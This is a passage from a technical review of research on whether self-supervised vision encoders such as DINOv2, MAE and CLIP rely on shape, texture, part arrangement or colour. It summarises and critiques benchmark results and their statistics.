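By 2022 many self-supervised encoders were transformers, and masked-image modelling had become a rival to contrastive training. *Understanding Masked Image Modeling via Learning Occlusion Invariant Feature* (2022) compared the shape bias of the masked autoencoder (MAE), the contrastive MoCo v3 and a supervised model. The supervised model had the lowest shape bias and MoCo v3 the highest. As the masked models trained for longer, their preference moved towards texture. The paper's explanation, which is a conjecture, is that these models quickly learn to complete the shape of a partly hidden object and spend the rest of their training learning to reproduce texture, because their target is the image itself or something close to it. A variant called C-MAE gives some reason to think that masking alone does not favour texture, since it also learns from masked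 images and its shape bias matched MoCo v3's.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?*, reached the same ordering by studying spatial frequency. Low frequencies carry the broad, slowly changing parts of an image, and high frequencies carry fine detail. Contrastive transformers relied on low frequencies and masked ones on high frequencies, so the researchers describe the first as more shape-oriented and the second as more texture-oriented. However, low frequency matches shape, and high frequency matches texture, only roughly. Sharp contours also contain high frequencies, so an encoder that follows fine edges would count as texture-oriented even though it uses local shape.

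In both studies, contrastive transformers are more shape-biased than masked ones. In the 2022 comparison, both kinds of transformer are also more shape-biased than a supervised model, whereas in the 2020 result most contrastive CNNs were about as texture-biased as supervised ones.

### Contrastive ResNet-50s on separate cue images

REFINED-BIAS, a benchmark that shows shape and texture in separate images, gives the clearest recent figures. Kim and colleagues tested three ResNet-50s trained without labels, one each with MoCo v3, SimCLR v2 and DINO. They class all three methods as contrastive, though DINO is a self-distillation method. The table compares these models with an ordinary supervised ResNet-50. The preference column applies the benchmark's formula to the two sensitivities, and the last column is the usual cue-conflict score.

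| ResNet-50 trained with | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Shape preference, separate images | Shape bias, cue conflict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labels | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| MoCo v3 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| SimCLR v2 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| DINO | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.16 |

All three have a higher shape preference than the supervised network on the separate images, and Kim and colleagues report the difference as significant (*p* = 0.009). They found no reliable difference between the groups in the cue-conflict scores (*p* = 0.684), the triplet test (*p* = 0.146) or the suppression test (*p* = 0.188).

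In the last column, MoCo v3 scored nine points above the supervised network, SimCLR v2 three points above and DINO six points below. Both *p*-values match a t-test of just three scores against the single supervised score. Such a test could hardly have found an effect when the networks disagreed this much, so *p* = 0.684 doesn't show that contrastive training made no difference. On the separate images the three networks happened to agree closely, which made *p* small. Three networks are too few to support much of a conclusion about contrastive training in general, on either set of images.

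The sensitivities also show that the three networks reached a similar preference in different ways. MoCo v3 and SimCLR v2 are only a little better than the supervised network at recognising shapes, and much worse at recognising textures. DINO gained more on shape (0.67 against 0.56) and lost little on texture. This makes DINO more useful than the other two for a learner that trains new layers on top of the embeddings, even though it ranks last in the cue-conflict column.

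### DINOv2, and the encoders without a score

Kim and colleagues put a linear probe on three frozen versions of DINOv2, a much larger successor to DINO, and tested whether each model's preference differed from 0.5. All three showed a significant shape preference both on REFINED-BIAS (*p* of 0.001 or less) and on the cue-conflict test (*p*-values of 0.030, 0.011 and far below 0.001). The three caption-trained OpenCLIP encoders also showed a significant shape preference on REFINED-BIAS, but only one of them did on the cue-conflict test.

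A *p*-value doesn't measure how far a score is from 0.5, and 0.5 is a questionable neutral point for REFINED-BIAS. It would mean "no preference" only if the shape and texture images were equally easy. People found the shapes easier, but the ImageNet-trained CNNs in the study named 63% of the textures and only 46% of the shapes. An encoder could therefore score above or below 0.5 because one set of images is easier for it.

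A supervised transformer makes a better comparison. By the same formula, the sensitivities that Kim and colleagues list give a shape preference of about 0.53 for each of the supervised transformers ViT-S and ViT-B, and 0.59 for CMT-B, which mixes convolution with attention. A preference above 0.5 on this benchmark is thus common among transformers trained on labels. The DINOv2 result establishes that a large self-supervised encoder can favour shape on both kinds of test, but not that training without labels is the reason.

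No paper seems to report a cue-conflict or triplet score for DINOv3 or for the JEPA models (joint-embedding predictive architectures), which learn to predict the embedding of a hidden part of an image from the visible parts. MAE was included in the 2022 comparison, and in 2025 *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* scored it on the conflict images along with 85 other networks, including BEiT and DINOv2. Masking the background raised scores across the board in that study, so the self-supervised transformers are as exposed to this flaw in the test as the older CNNs.

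The closest result for DINOv3 concerns a different ability. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) used ordinary photographs to train linear probes on the patch embeddings of 25 frozen transformers, including DINO, DINOv2, DINOv3, MAE and BEiT. The probes classified each patch as part of the main object or the background. The researchers then kept each photograph's outlines but filled the object and the background with random textures or flat colours.

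If an encoder separated objects by their usual textures, its probe should have failed on these images. Most probes did well, and several lost no accuracy. The networks trained on labelled object recognition, except for DeiT III, lost the most accuracy, and the masked-image models did best overall.

This ability is different from a preference for shape over texture. The images do not put the two cues in conflict, and finding an object's region is a different task from deciding which other object it resembles. The probes also worked best on the middle layers, whereas a word learner would usually receive the embedding from the end of the network. Still, the order of the models is a reason to be cautious about general claims. Masked-image models looked more texture-oriented than contrastive ones in 2022 and 2023, but here they did best on a task that had to rely on shape.

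### Architecture, data or test

The encoders of 2020 were mostly CNNs trained on ImageNet, and DINOv2 is a transformer trained on 142 million images. Some difference between them may have shifted the preference towards shape, but there are too many differences to identify the cause by comparing them directly.

Some evidence suggests that architecture affects how strongly an encoder prefers shape to texture. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) found that, among networks trained on labels, transformers have a stronger shape bias than ConvNeXt, a modern CNN. Among CLIP models the gap was marginal, so caption training may narrow it. In *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models*, de Paolis, Baroni and colleagues (2026) found that DINOv2, CLIP and an image-generating transformer represent textures similarly, despite their different objectives, and unlike the CNN VGG-19. They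 suggest that architecture may be responsible. Their comparison includes only one CNN, which was also trained differently from the transformers, and it measures which textures a network treats as alike, not whether the network prefers texture to shape.

Hermann and colleagues, however, replaced every convolution in a ResNet-50 with local attention, a transformer's core operation restricted to a small neighbourhood. The resulting network had a shape bias of 20.2%, against 23.2% for the ordinary ResNet-50, so attention alone is evidently not enough to raise shape bias. A transformer's attention usually spans the whole image, and its training recipe is usually different too. Either difference could account for the gap that the 2023 comparison found.

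The evidence that training data affects shape bias is weaker for self-supervised encoders, because none of these studies varied the training images while keeping the method and architecture fixed. The closest is the SimCLR control, which varied the augmentations and so changed the images the network saw. The augmentations account for SimCLR's advantage over the plain supervised network. It is not known whether training on 142 million photographs would have moved a 2020 contrastive ResNet-50 towards shape.

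The effect of the test is the best documented of the three, because two studies tested a ResNet-50 trained with DINO on the same conflict images and got opposite results. With a linear classifier, the DINO network chose shape 16% of the time, less often than the supervised ResNet-50 (22%). On triplets, the DINO network leaned towards shape, while the supervised network chose shape 2% of the time.

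The classifier is one likely cause. It learns to separate ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which include many dog breeds with similar outlines and different coats, and it will give weight to any texture information in the embedding that helps. Another likely cause is the strict matching rule in the triplets, which gives higher scores to encoders that preserve where things are in the picture, as the untrained network's score shows.

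## Can these encoders recognise an object from the arrangement of its parts?

In the most direct test, DINOv2 can often recognise an object from the arrangement of its parts. Some encoders trained with captions do better, but older convolutional networks mostly fail. Shape-bias scores do not show whether an encoder has this ability, because the encoder may choose by shape using local contours alone.

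### Rearranged silhouettes

The older evidence was negative. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (Baker, Lu and colleagues, 2018) tested AlexNet and VGG-19, two CNNs trained on ImageNet's labels. Neither network's first answer was right for any of 20 photographs of glass figurines or any of 40 outline drawings. Results were better for solid black silhouettes, where VGG-19's five most likely answers included the right name for 20 out of 40. For a bear whose outline consisted mostly of straight lines, its answers included "warplane", "stretcher" and "studio couch", which have straight edges but are not shaped like a bear. The researchers suspected that the network was matching short stretches of contour and ignoring how they fitted together.

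To check this, they took six silhouettes that VGG-19 had recognised (a camel, a hammer, a microphone, a warplane, a shirt and a violin) and altered each in two ways. In one version they moved the parts around, which destroyed the overall outline but kept most of the local edges. In the other they kept the overall outline but made its edges sawtoothed.

| | Parts rearranged | Sawtooth edge |
| --- | --- | --- |
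| VGG-19, right name among its top five | 5 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| People, one second's viewing | 23% correct | 92% correct |
| People, unlimited viewing | 37% correct | 97% correct |

The network failed on the silhouettes with sawtooth edges, while people failed on those with rearranged parts. Six pictures are very few, and the comparison favours the network, which had five guesses where people wrote down one name. Rearranging the parts did affect the network, which on average gave the right name 2.3 times as much probability when the silhouette was intact. But the sawtooth edge cut that probability by a factor of nearly 59, and it made no significant difference to people.

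In a related test in 2022, Nicholas Baker and James Elder cut silhouettes across the middle, flipped the lower half and rejoined the halves, which leaves most local features intact but in the wrong places. The study called these figures "Frankensteins", according to York University, where Elder works. They confused people but not the networks, according to eeDesignIt's *Brightest AI Models Don't Match Human Visual Processing*. The study also tried training and architecture changes meant to make networks more like the brain. AZoLifeSciences' *DCNNs are insensitive to object configuration* (2022) reports that these changes did not help, and that no network accurately predicted people's answers trial by trial. Elder speculated that networks would need training on tasks beyond naming categories.

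### Two animals from the same sixteen pieces

The Frankenstein method has two weaknesses. Flipping half of a symmetrical shape may change very little, and plain silhouettes can hide subtle differences in arrangement. Doshi, Fel and colleagues raise both objections in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* and replace the silhouettes with pairs of pictures made from identical pieces. They generate each pair with a diffusion model, which makes a picture from a text description by starting with random noise and gradually removing it.

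1. They chose two animals, say a wolf and an elephant, and one fixed way of shuffling a 4 × 4 grid.
2. At each step the model estimated what noise to remove if the picture was to become a wolf. It also estimated what noise to remove from the shuffled picture if that was to become an elephant.
3. They put the second estimate back into the original order, combined it with the first, and removed the result.
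4. The finished picture shows a wolf. Its 16 pieces in the shuffled order show an elephant.

The nine animals were bear, bunny, cat, elephant, frog, lizard, tiger, turtle and wolf, and the set has 72 pairs, or 144 pictures. The Configural Shape Score (CSS) is

CSS = pairs with both pictures named correctly / all pairs

A network that guesses at random among the nine animals gets both pictures in a pair right with probability 1/9 × 1/9 = 1/81, or about 1.2%. Scoring by pairs gives no credit for recognising a single piece. If a network answers "wolf" whenever it detects a certain patch of fur, it names the first picture correctly and the second wrongly, so it gets no credit for the pair. The rule is also strict, since a network that named each picture correctly 60% of the time, independently, would score only 36%.

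| Network | Learned from | CSS | Pairs out of 72 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Captions | 77.8% | 56 |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Images alone | 61.1% | 44 |
| ViT-B/16 | Labels | 23.6% | 17 |
| ResNet-50 | Labels | 16.7% | 12 |
| BagNet-33 | Labels | 5.5% | 4 |
| BagNet-9 | Labels | 2.8% | 2 |
| BagNet-17 | Labels | 1.4% | 1 |

The best of the 86 networks scored close to people, who saw each picture for 750 milliseconds and then chose one of nine icons. Accuracy on ordinary photographs predicted the score poorly. SigLIP and the supervised ViT-B/16 have nearly the same ImageNet accuracy (75.0% and 76.4%), yet SigLIP solved more than three times as many pairs. Each pair is worth 1.4 points, so small gaps in the table mean little. The researchers later made 1,440 pairs and retested every network, and the new scores correlated with the old at *r* = 0.99.

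The pieces a network receives differ slightly between the two arrangements, because the researchers cropped each 256-pixel picture to its central 224 pixels. This trims a strip from the outer pieces, and different pieces are on the outside in each arrangement. The missing strips seem unlikely to reveal which animal is shown.

A more serious worry is that a network could identify the animal from the new edges that appear where two pieces meet, without any view of the whole. BagNets help test this. They are CNNs whose units each cover at most 9, 17 or 33 pixels across, so they can detect features at a seam but cannot relate distant parts. They reach 41 to 61% accuracy on ImageNet but almost nothing on this puzzle, so seam features of that size are not enough to solve it.

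The pieces are 64 pixels wide, however, so a network might recognise a head formed by two or three neighbouring pieces and ignore the rest of the body. That would take some sensitivity to arrangement, but less than "global shape" suggests.

### Where in the network the parts come together

DINOv2-B/14 cuts an image into a 16 × 16 grid of patches, each 14 pixels wide, and processes them in 12 layers. In each layer, attention lets every patch draw information from the others, while an extra element, the class token, gathers a summary of the whole image. Doshi, Fel and colleagues restricted attention in one layer at a time, so that each patch could draw either only on patches within one or two steps of it or only on patches farther away. The class token kept full access in both conditions.

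With only near patches available, the class token changed sharply and the CSS fell, most of all in the middle layers. Little or nothing changed with only far patches. The supervised ViT-B/16 depended less on distant patches. When many layers were masked at once in all four sizes of DINOv2, masking the middle layers again did the most damage.

The two conditions removed very different amounts of input, which weakens the result. At most 13 of the 256 patches lie within two steps of any patch, counting the patch itself, so the near-only condition removed about 95% of the input and the far-only condition about 5%. Leaving each patch 13 others at random would have shown how much of the damage came from distance. The supervised transformer faced much the same imbalance and was harmed less, so the imbalance can't be the whole explanation. Two steps is also only 28 pixels, less than half the width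 of a puzzle piece, so some of the patches counted as "far" from a patch are in the same piece.

A second analysis needed no masking and so worked for CNNs as well. It used 60 picture pairs of each of three kinds:

- the same pieces showing different animals, as in an anagram
- different pieces showing different animals
- different pieces showing the same animal, such as two wolves from separate anagrams

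The researchers measured the cosine similarity of each pair at every layer. If an encoder mainly represents the pieces, the anagram pairs should be the most alike, and if it mainly represents the animal, the two wolves should be. In EVA-CLIP G/14, a caption-trained encoder that scored 77.8%, the anagram pairs were the most alike in the early layers. The same-animal pairs began to gain just past the midpoint and overtook the anagram pairs in the later layers. By the last layer, sharing pieces made no difference to similarity. In ResNet-50, the anagram pairs stayed the most alike through the last layer.

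The last-layer result applies directly to a prototype learner, which compares embeddings in this way. If a learner built on ResNet-50 had one of these wolves as its only example of a new word, it would tend to apply the word to the elephant made of the same pieces before applying it to another wolf.

Across all the networks, a higher CSS correlated with a stronger effect of the animal on last-layer similarity (*r* = 0.80) and a weaker effect of the pieces (*r* = −0.70). Among the DINOv2 models, the correlations were 0.94 and −0.86, but there are few of these models and they differ greatly in size, so these correlations may partly reflect size.

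### Training that raises shape bias but not the configural score

Training on restyled photographs, adversarial training, and keeping only the strongest responses in each layer all raise the cue-conflict score, but they left the CSS almost unchanged. These methods may weaken the influence of texture without teaching a network anything about how parts are arranged. For a ResNet-50 trained on restyled photographs, maps of the image regions that drove its answers still showed small, texture-rich fragments.

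*Configural-Shape Representation in Deep Neural Networks* (Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez, 2024), an earlier study from the same group, found this with a different measure. It compares a network's response to a photograph with its response to an altered copy. Its index, for which a perfect score is 1, is high if the response stays the same when the photograph is moved, rotated or resized, but changes when the photograph is cut into tiles and shuffled. Training on restyled images nearly quadrupled ResNet-50's shape bias but raised its index only from 0.242 to 0.250. Adversarial training added 0.511 to the shape bias and 0.08 to the index.

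That study found low to modest sensitivity to arrangement in all 92 of its networks. The anagram results a year later were more encouraging. The choice of networks may explain much of the difference, since the 2024 set had only seven vision transformers and three self-supervised CNNs, and did not include DINOv2 or SigLIP.

Across the 86 networks of 2025, CSS and shape bias correlated at *r* = 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. The shape-bias score in this comparison was a corrected one:

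corrected shape bias = √(shape choices / (shape choices + texture choices)) × √(shape choices / all trials)

The second factor penalises networks that seldom name either cue. In the example from Kim and colleagues, a weak and a strong network both score 0.80 on the usual ratio, but with this factor the weak one drops to 0.25 while the strong one stays at 0.80. Even after this correction, shape bias predicted other abilities less well than CSS did. CSS correlated at 0.81 with robustness to noise and at 0.76 with reliance on the object over its background, while shape bias correlated at 0.62 and 0.32.

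### Is self-supervised training responsible?

The anagram pictures show dark paint on a grey background, so the CSS doesn't test the use of colour. It also can't show which cue a network would follow when shape and texture conflict, because the two pictures in a pair have the same texture. The painted style is unlike most training photographs, which could put some networks at a disadvantage. Doshi, Fel and colleagues reply that even low-scoring networks can name single anagram pictures, so the style is probably not the main obstacle.

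DINOv2's score also depends on labels, because the researchers identified the animals with the classifier supplied with the model, which had learned ImageNet's 1,000 labelled classes. They gave each of the nine animals the highest score among its matching ImageNet classes, such as the four kinds of bear, and took the top-scoring animal as the answer.

The encoder was trained without labels, but labels determined which features of its embedding counted as evidence for "wolf". The 61.1% result is therefore good evidence that the arrangement of parts can be decoded from the embedding, but weaker evidence about which pictures have similar DINOv2 embeddings. The similarity analysis addresses that question, and its correlations for DINOv2 are consistent with the 61.1% result.

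The networks also classified the pictures in different ways. SigLIP used its own text encoder to compare each picture with the names of the animals. For the masked models MAE and BEiT, the researchers used versions with fine-tuned classifiers, so training on labels may have changed the encoders as well.

Some supervised transformers score much closer to DINOv2 than the standard ViT-B/16 does. The standard ViT-B/16 records where each patch came from by learning a separate code for each location, but Doshi, Fel and colleagues also tested supervised versions with other schemes. One that encodes the relative positions of patches scored 38.9%. Rotary encoding, which builds the relative position of two patches into the attention between them, scored 51.4%, and the best combination reached 52.8%, or 38 pairs against DINOv2's 44. If nothing else about their training differed, changing how a supervised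 network encodes position closes more than three quarters of the gap with DINOv2.

The researchers still credit DINOv2's result mainly to its training, in which the network must match small crops of an image to a view of the whole. That is plausible, but they did not vary the training method while keeping the architecture and data fixed, and DINOv2 learned from far more images than the supervised ViT-B/16.

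Scale seems to help models recognise objects in fragmented drawings. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) tested how well people and a very large set of models could recognise objects from broken pieces of contour. With 35% of the pieces left, people named half of the objects, while the models were barely above chance, even after their classifiers were adapted. Larger models trained on more data did better, and GPT-4o was nearly indistinguishable from people. Most encoders that can recognise intact pictures therefore still struggle to join scattered edges into a whole.

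### Figure, grouping and position in the DINO models

Three studies from 2026 examine abilities that seem necessary for recognising an object from the arrangement of its parts, and two of them include DINOv3. The first, *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers*, trained linear probes on photographs to tell object from background, and most of the probes still worked when random textures replaced the real ones.

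A simple baseline makes that result less impressive. A program that knows the true regions and picks one by its area is right for 94.4% of patches in the retextured images, compared with 93.9% for the DINO-B probe and 93.3% for the DINOv2-B probe. The study therefore also used artificial images in which area is a poor guide. Each isolates one cue that people may use to pick out a figure: a shape enclosed by its background, a region that bulges outwards, a stripe with parallel edges, or a column with symmetrical edges. The table gives the accuracy of the probes trained on photographs.

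| | Textures replaced | Enclosed | Convex | Parallel | Symmetrical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINO-B | 93.9% | 95.1% | 67.2% | 52.7% | 50.7% |
| DINOv2-B | 93.3% | 91.8% | 64.2% | 57.4% | 52.1% |
| DINOv2-L | 95.8% | 96.1% | 67.7% | 65.2% | 55.2% |
| DINOv3-B | 95.7% | 96.3% | 60.7% | 53.1% | 52.5% |
| DINOv3-L | 96.7% | 96.8% | 64.0% | 59.2% | 53.2% |
| Area alone | 94.4% | 66.0% | 54.8% | 62.7% | 52.3% |

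The enclosed shapes give the strongest evidence that these encoders represent outlines, because the shapes were random and unfamiliar and a rule using area alone did badly on them. Parallel and symmetrical edges test the arrangement of parts more closely, since each cue depends on how two separate contours relate. On these, most of the DINO probes did no better than the area rule, or did worse. Probes trained directly on the artificial images reached 86 to 92% for parallel edges and 65 to 82% for symmetry, so the information was partly decodable, but the probes trained on photographs made little use of it. Researchers also dispute how much symmetry helps people, so the failure on symmetry may not be a difference between these encoders and human vision.

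In the second study, *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2026) tested how well people and encoders can tell whether two points belong to the same object. They put two dots on photographs of everyday scenes, and 72 students answered "same" or "different" as fast as they could while looking at the central dot. The final set had 255 images with four dot placements each, or 1,020 trials. The students were right 90% of the time. For each encoder, the researchers trained a small network on about 30,000 other trials to give the answer from the encoder's last-layer features at the two dots.

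| Encoder | Learned from | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv3 ViT-B | Images alone | 91.9% |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | Images alone | 89.0% |
| MAE ViT-B | Images alone | 80.7% |
| DINO ViT-B | Images alone | 76.5% |
| ViT-B, larger ImageNet | Labels | 72.2% |
| ViT-B, standard ImageNet | Labels | 70.6% |

DINOv3's lead over people means little, because people had to answer quickly about a dot in the corner of their eye. The harder test was to predict how long people took on each trial, and DINOv3 did best there too. To find out why, the researchers measured how reliably the patch under the central dot was more similar to patches on the same object than to patches elsewhere. Across nine encoders, this measure, which needed no training, had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the fit to human reaction times.

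Adeli and colleagues also retrained four supervised networks to copy DINOv3's pattern of similarities between patches, and grouping accuracy rose by about 8 to 18 points. This is better evidence for a cause than the correlation, but it does not isolate the effect of self-supervised training. DINOv2 and DINOv3 had much larger training sets than the original DINO, which beat the supervised ViT-B on standard ImageNet by only six points and did worse than MAE. They acknowledge that their set of models does not fully separate architecture from training method.

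The third study, *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026), comes from the same Harvard departments as the anagrams and looks for the mechanism behind DINOv2's score. It splits what the network holds for each patch into three parts:

patch activation = overall average + position + content

The position part is the average over many images at that location, minus the overall average. The content part is the remainder, which depends on the particular image. The study applied this to DINOv2-B/14 and a supervised ViT-B/16, using 5,000 ImageNet photographs. In DINOv2, the position parts kept the layout of a two-dimensional grid through every layer. In the supervised network, they had collapsed almost to a line by layer 5, so neighbouring patches no longer had neighbouring codes. DINOv2's content parts also changed more from layer to layer, which might mean that a patch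 showing an eye comes to represent an eye within a face.

The study proposes that DINOv2 can recognise whole shapes because it keeps the grid while enriching the content. This remains a conjecture, because the comparison has only one network of each kind, and they differ in training data and patch size as well as in the use of labels. No experiment damaged DINOv2's grid to see whether its CSS fell. The idea does fit the finding that supervised transformers with relative position codes scored much higher than the standard version.

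The three studies agree that DINO encoders hold more information about whole objects than many supervised transformers do, but their results differ for DeiT III, the recipe Adeli and colleagues used to train their supervised ViT-B networks. In the figure-ground study, DeiT III's base model scored 94.0% on retextured images, level with DINO-B and slightly above DINOv2-B. In the dot task, DeiT III scored at least 17 points below DINOv2. Telling one main object from its background is easier than separating two overlapping objects, which may account for part of the gap.

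The choice of layer may explain more of the difference. The figure-ground study used each network's best layer, usually near the middle, whereas the dot task used the last. In DINOv3, similarity within objects grew stronger with depth. In the decomposition study, however, exact position became harder to recover with depth in both DINOv2 and the supervised transformer. A linear probe could read a patch's location almost perfectly in the early layers, but only about 20% of the time in the deepest ones.

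## How much do these encoders rely on colour?

Most of the encoders tested carry plenty of information about colour, but no study seems to show that a large self-supervised encoder prefers colour to shape. The cue-conflict images can't show whether one does, because style transfer copies colour along with texture. A network that labels a cat in elephant skin "elephant" may be responding to the grey as much as to the wrinkles. Researchers have to vary colour separately to measure its effect.

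### Shape against colour in a supervised network

In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, published a year before the cue-conflict images appeared, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) ran a version of the dax test with colour as the rival cue. They added a very simple word learner to Inception, a CNN trained on ImageNet's labels. The learner stored one example of each of two new words, then gave a third image the word whose example had the nearer embedding. One example matched the third image in shape and the other in colour.

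The images came in two sets. The first, from Linda Smith's stimuli for children, had ten triples of objects, each on five backgrounds, making 50 triples. The second had 30 triples that one of the researchers collected from the web, choosing objects unlikely to appear in ImageNet. One of these triples had a silver tuning fork, with a silver guitar capo as its colour match and a black tuning fork as its shape match.

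The learner chose the shape match on 68% of the first set and 97% of the second. The web images probably made the choice easier, since two tuning forks share their prongs, proportions and category as well as their outline.

Ritter and colleagues trained Inception 15 times from different random starting weights to see how much the result depended on chance. All 15 networks had almost the same accuracy on ImageNet.

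| | Start of training | End of training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smith's objects, mean shape score | 0.448 | 0.628 |
| Standard deviation across runs | 0.084 | 0.049 |
| Web images, mean shape score | 0.593 | 0.958 |
| Standard deviation across runs | 0.073 | 0.037 |

The runs differed only modestly at the end of training, although the researchers emphasise this variation. The standard deviation was 0.049, which is two or three triples in a set of 50. The shape score rose by more than this during training. On Smith's objects the networks began with a slight preference for colour and ended with a preference for shape, and they switched long before training finished. A network's final shape score had no reliable relation to its accuracy (*r* = 0.15 on Smith's objects).

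Ritter and colleagues then replaced the simple learner with a Matching Network, a more elaborate learner that trains on many small word-learning problems while the encoder stays frozen. Its shape scores were 70% and 100%, close to those of the underlying encoder. Each of 45 such learners started with its own encoder's bias and kept it throughout training, since learning words from ImageNet photographs did not require changing it.

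These results show a preference for shape over colour but don't cover texture. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that early studies may have found a shape bias in networks because colour was the only alternative they offered. A supervised network can consistently prefer shape to colour and still prefer texture to shape.

### Colour before and after training

Colour is easier to recover from an untrained network than shape or texture. For *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) made 100,000 artificial images by combining ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, with 100 versions of each combination. They then trained linear probes on the upper layers of untrained AlexNets and ResNet-50s. The probes recovered colour best, followed by shape and then texture, and their colour accuracy was perfect on AlexNet's last convolutional layer and on ResNet-50. This is possible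 because a filter with random weights still responds differently to red and to blue.

Next they trained networks to classify the same images by one property while the other two varied independently. The property a network was trained to classify became easier to decode than before training, unless decoding was already perfect. The other two became harder to decode but stayed above chance.

The properties of real objects are rarely separated so cleanly, so Hermann and Lampinen also made two properties predict the label equally well. If every triangle is red and every trapezoid is orange, a network can learn the labels from either property alone. When colour and shape were paired in this way, colour was much easier to decode from the trained networks. Shape was easier to decode than texture. In two of AlexNet's upper layers, shape was even harder to decode than in an untrained network, although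 it predicted the label perfectly.

A network can also rely on an easy cue when a harder one predicts the label better. In a separate experiment without images, a small network received strings of ones and zeros containing an easy cue and a difficult one. The difficult cue agreed with the label 90% of the time, but the network relied on the easy cue once that cue agreed 80% of the time.

This order of preference seems to contradict Ritter and colleagues, who found shape ahead of colour. The difference probably comes from how well colour predicts the labels. It predicted them perfectly in Hermann and Lampinen's paired images, but often doesn't in ImageNet, where a car or a cup can be any colour, so a network trained to name cars may learn to rely less on colour. The shape score in Ritter's networks started about even and rose during training, which fits this explanation, but neither study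 tested it.

All the trained networks in both studies learned from labels. A self-supervised network cannot learn from labels that colour is unhelpful, so whether colour is worth keeping depends on its training task. Contrastive training randomly changes image colours partly to make colour less useful.

In Hermann and Lampinen's experiment with ones and zeros, a network trained to report both clues produced similarities between inputs that closely resembled those of a network trained on the easy clue alone. The difficult clue could be read from the network, but it had little effect on which inputs the network represented as similar. An easy property such as colour could dominate a prototype learner's similarity scores in the same way.

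### How well frozen encoders encode colour

Later studies have measured colour in self-supervised transformers directly. In *Beyond Color Geometry*, Igali and Shamoi (2026) drew each of 330 standard colour samples as a flat patch and as a shaded sphere. They compared the embeddings of eleven encoders with a model of colour naming based on a survey of 2,496 people, in which a colour can be, for instance, partly red and partly brown. Their score is the rank correlation between the differences among colours in an encoder's embeddings and the differences in the naming model, so it is high if colours that people name differently are far apart in the embeddings.

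On the spheres, the two MAE encoders scored 0.67, ahead of the base-size DINOv2 and CLIP at 0.58 and 0.56. The gap widened after the researchers controlled for ordinary physical colour difference, with MAE at about 0.46, DINOv2 at 0.25 and CLIP at 0.21. Igali and Shamoi suggest that MAE keeps colour because it has to fill in missing pixels. They also point out that the encoders differ in training data and size as well as training task.

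The researchers trained one linear probe to name the colour of the main object in photographs and another to name the colour of the background. With caption-trained encoders, the probes scored 12 to 14 points higher on the object than on the background. The gap was 7 to 11 points for DINOv2 and the label-trained encoders, while the MAE encoders did about equally well on both. So MAE's embedding seems to record the colour of the whole scene, while DINOv2's seems to favour the colour of the main object somewhat. Part of this difference may arise because the researchers averaged MAE's patches, including the background, but took only the class token from the label-trained transformers.

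*Beyond the Doors of Perception* (2024) found that the early layers of transformers pretrained with CLIP or DINOv2 represent an object's shape and colour in separate linear subspaces, or sets of directions in the embedding space. The researchers could replace the colour in one object's representation with another's without changing the shape. This is close to the invented encoder with one number for shape and one for texture, and it doesn't show whether shape or colour would count for more when two objects are compared.

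Fine colour distinctions are harder to assess. In *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?*, Ehab, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2026) tested more than 50 encoders against the smallest colour differences people can see. For each of 18 reference colours, they sampled 250 nearby colours that people would confuse with it and 250 that people would not. They then took the 250 samples closest to the reference in each encoder's embedding and measured their overlap with the confusable set as intersection over union. Self-supervised encoders generally ranked highest, but the best score was about 0.22, and picking 250 samples at random should give about 0.33. Either every encoder did worse than chance or the calculation differed from the description, so the ranking is weak evidence.

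### Colour in a child's-eye encoder

The training images can matter as much as the method. Batsell, Tsutsui and Wen (2025), in *Benchmarking Attribute Discrimination in Infant-Scale Vision-Language Models*, used an image generator to make 7,236 pictures of 67 kinds of everyday object. Each kind has 108 images, covering every combination of nine colours, three sizes (how much of the frame the object fills), two textures (smooth and bumpy) and two styles.

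The study tested six models. Two were CNNs with the same architecture, both trained with DINO, one on video from a child's head camera and the other on ImageNet. A third, CVCL, was trained on the head-camera video and transcripts of the parents' speech. The rest were CLIP, SigLIP and a CNN trained on ImageNet's labels.

The image-only test also used prototypes, but for properties rather than words. For colour, the model chose the colour whose prototype was nearest to the test image, which the researchers left out of the averages that formed the prototypes. All the choices showed the same kind of object and matched in the properties not being tested, so shape and object type couldn't help. Chance was 25% for colour and size and 33% for texture.

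The two models trained on the child's video did poorly on colour and well on size. CLIP, SigLIP and the ImageNet-trained DINO showed the reverse pattern. All six models did about equally well on texture. Batsell and colleagues present these results as charts without exact percentages.

The two DINO encoders share an architecture and a training method but differ in their training images. Something about the head-camera footage, or the amount of it, leaves colour a weak signal in the embedding, though Batsell and colleagues don't identify what. CVCL did about as badly as the DINO encoder trained on the same video, so adding the parents' speech didn't help.

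They also tested whether CVCL, CLIP and SigLIP could connect colour words to images. Each model compared a picture with phrases such as "red cup" and "blue cup" and chose the closest. CLIP and SigLIP were nearly perfect. CVCL was at chance for every colour, and its wrong answers were spread evenly. Every colour word in the test was common in the parents' speech, so a shortage of words doesn't explain the failure. A learner can hear "red" many times and still not learn it if the embeddings of red and blue cups are barely different, though CVCL's small training set could also be the cause.

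CLIP and SigLIP did less well with size words, and accuracy depended heavily on the word. CVCL was right 17.0% of the time with "big" and 41.3% with "huge", while SigLIP ranged from 35.2% with "big" to 57.6% with "tiny". So CVCL distinguished sizes well visually but was unreliable with size words.

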